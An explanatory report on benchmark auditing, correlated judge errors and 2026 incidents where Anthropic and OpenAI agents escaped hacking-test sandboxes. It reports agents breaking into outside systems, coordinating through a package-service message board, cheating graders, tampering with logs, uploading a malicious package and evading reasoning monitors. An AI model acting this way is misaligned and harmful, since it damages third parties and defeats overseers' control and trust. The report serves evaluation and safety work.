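The BIXBench results show why agreement between models is a poor test of correctness. Counting only faults that at least three models matched exactly would discard 9 of the 20 that at least one model found. All five models missed an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio", so a task can be faulty even when no model reports a problem. The models also reported different kinds of fault. Only GPT-5.4 reported that judging models favoured one method over equally valid ones, while the two Claude models reported most of the problems with random variation.

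Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing randomly among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than it, especially those from the same company.

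Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, turned this into an estimate of how much a panel of judges is worth. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five small open models, each prompted in two different ways, made up a panel of ten judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. At an error rate of 8%, that correlation means that when one judge is wrong, another is wrong too about 60% of the time. Independent judges would coincide 8% of the time.

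These judges were choosing the better of two responses, so the exact numbers may not carry over to audits. Switching to a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models, though it couldn't separate the effect of shared training from that of disagreement among the human raters.

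The risk is greatest when one model family writes, solves and audits the tasks. Suppose a model writes the web-server task and counts status codes of 400 or higher as "failed", but leaves this definition out of the instructions. A solver from the same family uses the same definition and passes. A model from another company counts only codes of 500 or higher, which mark errors by the server itself, and fails. The suite then favours the family that wrote it, and an auditor from that family misses the problem because it also interprets "failed" as 400 or higher.

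ABA's auditor is a Claude model, and several of the top agents on the leaderboards ABA recalculated also run on Claude. If the auditor overlooks ambiguities that Claude agents happen to resolve correctly, the recalculated rankings will still include tasks that are unfair to agents running on other models. Neither the ABA nor the BenchGuard experiments measured how often this happens. Auditing with a model from a second family and comparing the rankings would be a simple check.

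Researchers can test auditors without relying on another model's opinion by planting faults for them to find. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) planted faults in records of agents' work. When a record contained two faults, the auditors reported exactly one of them in 62–100% of tasks and both in at most 33%. The prompts told them to expect a single fault, which probably explains part of the result and is a reason not to tell auditors how many faults to expect. The experiment's first answer key wrongly penalised an auditor for reporting a real fault that the researchers hadn't meant to plant.

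### Who decides a disputed case?

People can settle some findings by looking up a fact or running a test. In MMMU-Pro, a suite of questions about images, the keyed answer to one question is that Fra Angelico made a painting for a royal palace. ABA's auditor pointed out that he painted it for a convent, which anyone can look up. If an auditor reports that a grader rejects correct solutions, someone can write a correct solution and run the grader on it.

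Other disputes are about what a competent person would assume. In one BIXBench task, the reference solution leaves out two samples, and the instruction doesn't mention this. All five BenchGuard models called this a serious fault, but the expert reviewers had let it stand. Tu and colleagues suggest that the solution's writer had a scientific reason for removing the samples. The models are right that the instruction omits this, but only biologists can say whether a good analyst would drop the samples unprompted. Experts can also be too strict. In another task, they added a requirement for a decimal answer, although the grader already accepted percentages.

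A reviewer's verdict can also be hard to assess. One task in Toolathlon, a suite of tool-use tasks, requires the agent to list sources for various AI models and prefer official ones. ABA's auditor reported that the only source the grader accepts for one model is a private individual's copy of the code. The human reviewer rejected this finding, but the paper doesn't explain why, so we can't assume it was a false alarm. Having two reviewers judge each finding separately would show how much the precision figures depend on the reviewer.

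Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve every repair, because a repair changes what the task measures. The benchmark's creators know what they intended, but an outside specialist who has tried the task using only the instruction can more easily notice what the instruction leaves out.

Developers of the tested models have an interest in the outcome. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could raise a score by selectively excluding flagged tasks, and they published every finding with its evidence so that others can contest it. An evaluator can reduce this risk further by deciding which tasks to drop before anyone calculates how dropping them would change each model's score.

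## What did the test-environment failures of 2026 show about checking inside AI companies?

In a hacking test, the evaluation harness has to keep the agent away from every computer outside the test. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that their isolation had failed and agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had run the tests without the safeguards that block hacking in their released models, to measure the models' full ability.

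### What the evaluators believed and what was true

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers tests in which Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's network. The prompt said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor that provided the environment, had noticed. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

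At OpenAI, the agents were attempting ExploitGym, a suite of difficult hacking tasks. They weren't supposed to have internet access either, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they could install software through a package service on OpenAI's network. That service could reach the internet, and the agents got out through it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
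| What the evaluators believed | The agent had no internet access | The agent could reach only an internal package service |
| What was true | The connection was open | The package service offered a way out |
| What revealed the error | A search of old transcripts | A security alert about unusual account activity |
| How long it took | About three months for the earliest of the first three incidents | 11 days, from 8 to 19 July |

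Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents in 141,006 runs. The evidence had been in the transcripts since April, but nobody had looked for it.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. The same contractor had built all four evaluations. The Next Web had reported in the summer on three breaches at three companies that shared a vendor, and its article *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the "evaluation supply chain". The article also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. A contractor's mistake can affect all of its clients, much as a bug in a shared framework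 can affect all of its users.

OpenAI's failure was harder to prevent, because the isolation was set up as intended and the agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about. Some outsiders still blame the design, including Jason Keirstead, a technology executive at LangGuard AI, who told The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI allowed it because some tasks need to install packages. CAISI makes a similar compromise in its restricted hacking tests. Evaluators can avoid this compromise by installing the packages when they build the container image, unless choosing the software is part of the task.

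### Warnings that didn't stop the tests

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using the package service to exchange messages with other agents and had reached the internet despite the restrictions. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised the responders that they didn't need to stop it.

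On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of the package service. They took it offline, but the leaders of the response did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, two weeks after the June alert.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. An alert at that point would also have given much less warning than the two weeks OpenAI actually had.

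A more relevant change is that OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Whether this rule would have stopped the June run depends on the severity rating the alert would have received.

### Broken tasks contributed to both failures

Some of the trouble began with ordinary faults in tasks. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was impossible because it relied on linked files and the sandbox blocked the links. Four days later, another agent couldn't reach a file it needed and left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. The note was the first entry on what became a message board for the agents.

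Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the suite but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents were more than 40 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. The 198 tasks may have been sound but too hard, since some tasks in the suite may have no known solution.

Anthropic's incidents were similar. In two of the first three, Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target and looked for others. In the fourth, it broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Checking that a task can be solved is therefore a safety measure as well as a way to get accurate scores.

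The message board also undermined ExploitGym's scores. Agents that share discoveries aren't making independent attempts, so their results don't show what one agent can do alone. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has an item about clearing files between attempts, which would cover this if an assessor thought to apply it to the package service.

OpenAI's grader had a separate fault. The public version of ExploitGym checks that the agent found the flag and used the intended vulnerability, but OpenAI's internal version checked only for the flag. Most of the agents already had the correct flag by cheating, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted it. But some had read the public version online and kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version didn't include.

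Faulty tasks can also affect the model itself if a company trains it on them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

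Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, to measure the harm. In simulated tests, the model made more severe attempts to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems than it had made before this training. This supports the view that wrong acceptances are especially harmful in training. However, a normal training run would contain a much smaller share of such environments, and the result comes from Anthropic itself.

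### Which checks address these errors

| Check | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Test isolation before a run | Required before every hacking evaluation | Developing regular automated tests |
| Alerts during a run | A classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person | Monitors read the reasoning of its most capable models and page staff |
| Clear responsibility | Contractors commit to a set of practices | Drafting rules on who can stop or restart a run |
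| Search of past runs | 141,006 runs, then about 481 million transcripts | Millions of training and evaluation runs |

The simplest isolation test is a script that runs inside the container before the agent starts. It tries to contact several outside addresses, both directly and through any service the container can use. Only the connection to the model should work, and if any other connection does, the run doesn't start. Such a test would probably have exposed Anthropic's open connection in seconds, but it would have missed OpenAI's problem, because there was no way out until agents exploited unknown flaws.

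To find flaws of that kind, Anthropic asks contractors to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. People supervise the trial closely, and the model has to stop and report if it escapes. Even a long trial can miss an escape route that one agent in thousands would find.

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first three incidents involved 6 runs out of 141,006. If reviewers read a random 5% of the transcripts and recognised every problem, they would have had a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the six:

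1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26

They would have had to read about 39% of the transcripts to reach 95%. A connection test takes far less work, because it can find an open connection before any agent uses it.

Reviewing transcripts afterwards also can't undo the damage. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic says the affected runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a live alert could have stopped some of them well before they ended.

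Anthropic tested its new monitors on the first three incidents and found that those that block actions in real time reliably catch such behaviour. Those that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated as true. A simple rule that flags any outside connection avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model's reasoning.

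Anthropic now also tells evaluators to state what is off limits, phrased as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a fact ("You do not have internet access"). If the stated fact is wrong, the model may misread what it finds. Clearer limits seem to help some models more than others. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with added hints that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 mostly carried on as the evidence that its surroundings were real grew stronger, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

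Written limits and live monitoring are especially important when a test needs the internet. In August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. No isolation test could have prevented this, because UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

Assigning responsibility is the least developed of these checks. Anthropic's practices set out what a contractor should verify, but they don't require the two companies to name one person who confirms that the environment is sealed. A misunderstanding like the one with Irregular could therefore happen again, with each side assuming that the other had checked. A signed test result for each environment would show who had checked what.

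### How far to trust a search of old transcripts

Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search because it never examined the relevant transcripts. It had relied on an AI agent to find runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Calculations of how many transcripts to read assume that the sample comes from the whole collection, so reading more transcripts doesn't help find problems in a part that was left out.

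The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. Its first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but only weak evidence of high sensitivity. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ = 0.05). Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. Planting artificial incidents of other kinds would have been a better test.

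The result also depends on what counts as severe. In October, The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* relayed a Bloomberg report on further cases that Anthropic had disclosed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about a murder through a police website, and Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic considers these cases less serious than the earlier ones, so they don't contradict its September statement, but they show how much that statement could leave out.

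The outside evaluator METR (2026) also searched its own evaluations and reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to 13 July. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that OpenAI defined the incident as 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the message board that week. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then worked for days to make the grader accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. Evaluators should therefore store transcripts where the agent can't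 change them.

The investigation concerned the agents' behaviour and started in late June, so it provides no independent account of why OpenAI's staff didn't act on what they saw in May. OpenAI says it is still reviewing that. It also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but this made CrowdStrike not fully independent.

| Finding | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|
| Someone broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew its agents were involved |
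| OpenAI's agents worked together and tried to fool the grader | Wijk and colleagues |
| OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May | None cited |
| OpenAI's current monitors would have given more than a day's warning | None cited |
| Claude uploaded a malicious package | Anthropic published the transcript, so others can check |
| Anthropic's second search found no more incidents as severe | None cited |
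| The new checks work in practice | None cited |

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents over an initial eight weeks. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic found the transcripts missing from its first search while collecting material for METR, before the investigation began.

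Anthropic has also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude appeared to believe it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that the company shouldn't have made such strong claims based on Claude's stated beliefs. The open connection was still a fault in the setup, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

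Other recent reviews show how much access can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of their review, but it redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

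METR, an independent reviewer, disagreed with Anthropic on one point in the November review, arguing that the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. But according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates in the accompanying assessment. Scripps News also reports that METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it model access and free usage. Neither review was an audit of test environments.

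### What companies publish and what they withhold

Most outsiders see a company's evaluation results in a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks published when the model is released. Anthropic regularly runs these hacking evaluations before a release. It had described milder forms of the models' misconduct in earlier system cards, but its testing before release didn't reveal that they could behave this badly. Anthropic also couldn't have warned readers about the open connection in a system card, because it didn't know the connection was open. But a company could use the card to report who last tested the isolation, when and how.

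The reporting items in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist are a standard for judging these disclosures. They include publishing the evaluation harness and estimating the effect of known flaws. CAISI came closer to meeting this standard when it published the cheating rates in its own evaluations.

The companies' incident reports describe harm in detail but include little about scores. An agent with unintended internet access might look up an answer, as some agents did on Cybench, but Anthropic's July report gives no corrected results. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader lacked a check, but its summary doesn't state whether any published ExploitGym score came from the grader without that check.

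Someone trying to repeat an experiment needs to know which scaffold was used, but even that can be unclear. OpenAI reports that agents became over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they used its production scaffold and system prompt. Its summary says this was ChatGPT's scaffold, while part of the technical report says it was the one for Codex, its coding agent.

Anthropic said it withheld most transcripts in July to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked. This is a good reason, since a transcript can contain passwords and describe weaknesses that the victim hasn't fixed. Evaluators also have reason to keep private tasks secret, to prevent contamination.

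Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, was not satisfied with Anthropic's answers to his questions. In a letter to the company, Casar (2026) objected that while Anthropic withholds the logs, nobody outside the company can evaluate its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. He also asked whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, who was responsible for reviewing the network logs, and whether the three incidents were the only ones.

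Answering those questions wouldn't expose a victim or reveal a test task, so the reasons for withholding transcripts don't apply to them. The fourth incident's disclosure later in September answered the last question. Giving an independent reviewer full access to the logs is a reasonable compromise, provided the reviewer can report what the company removed.

METR estimates that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder. The US government has told AI companies to notify those affected by their models' actions and to fix the problems, The Insider reports. These steps help the victims, but outsiders can't learn from them whether the company's tests were properly isolated or its scores were correct.
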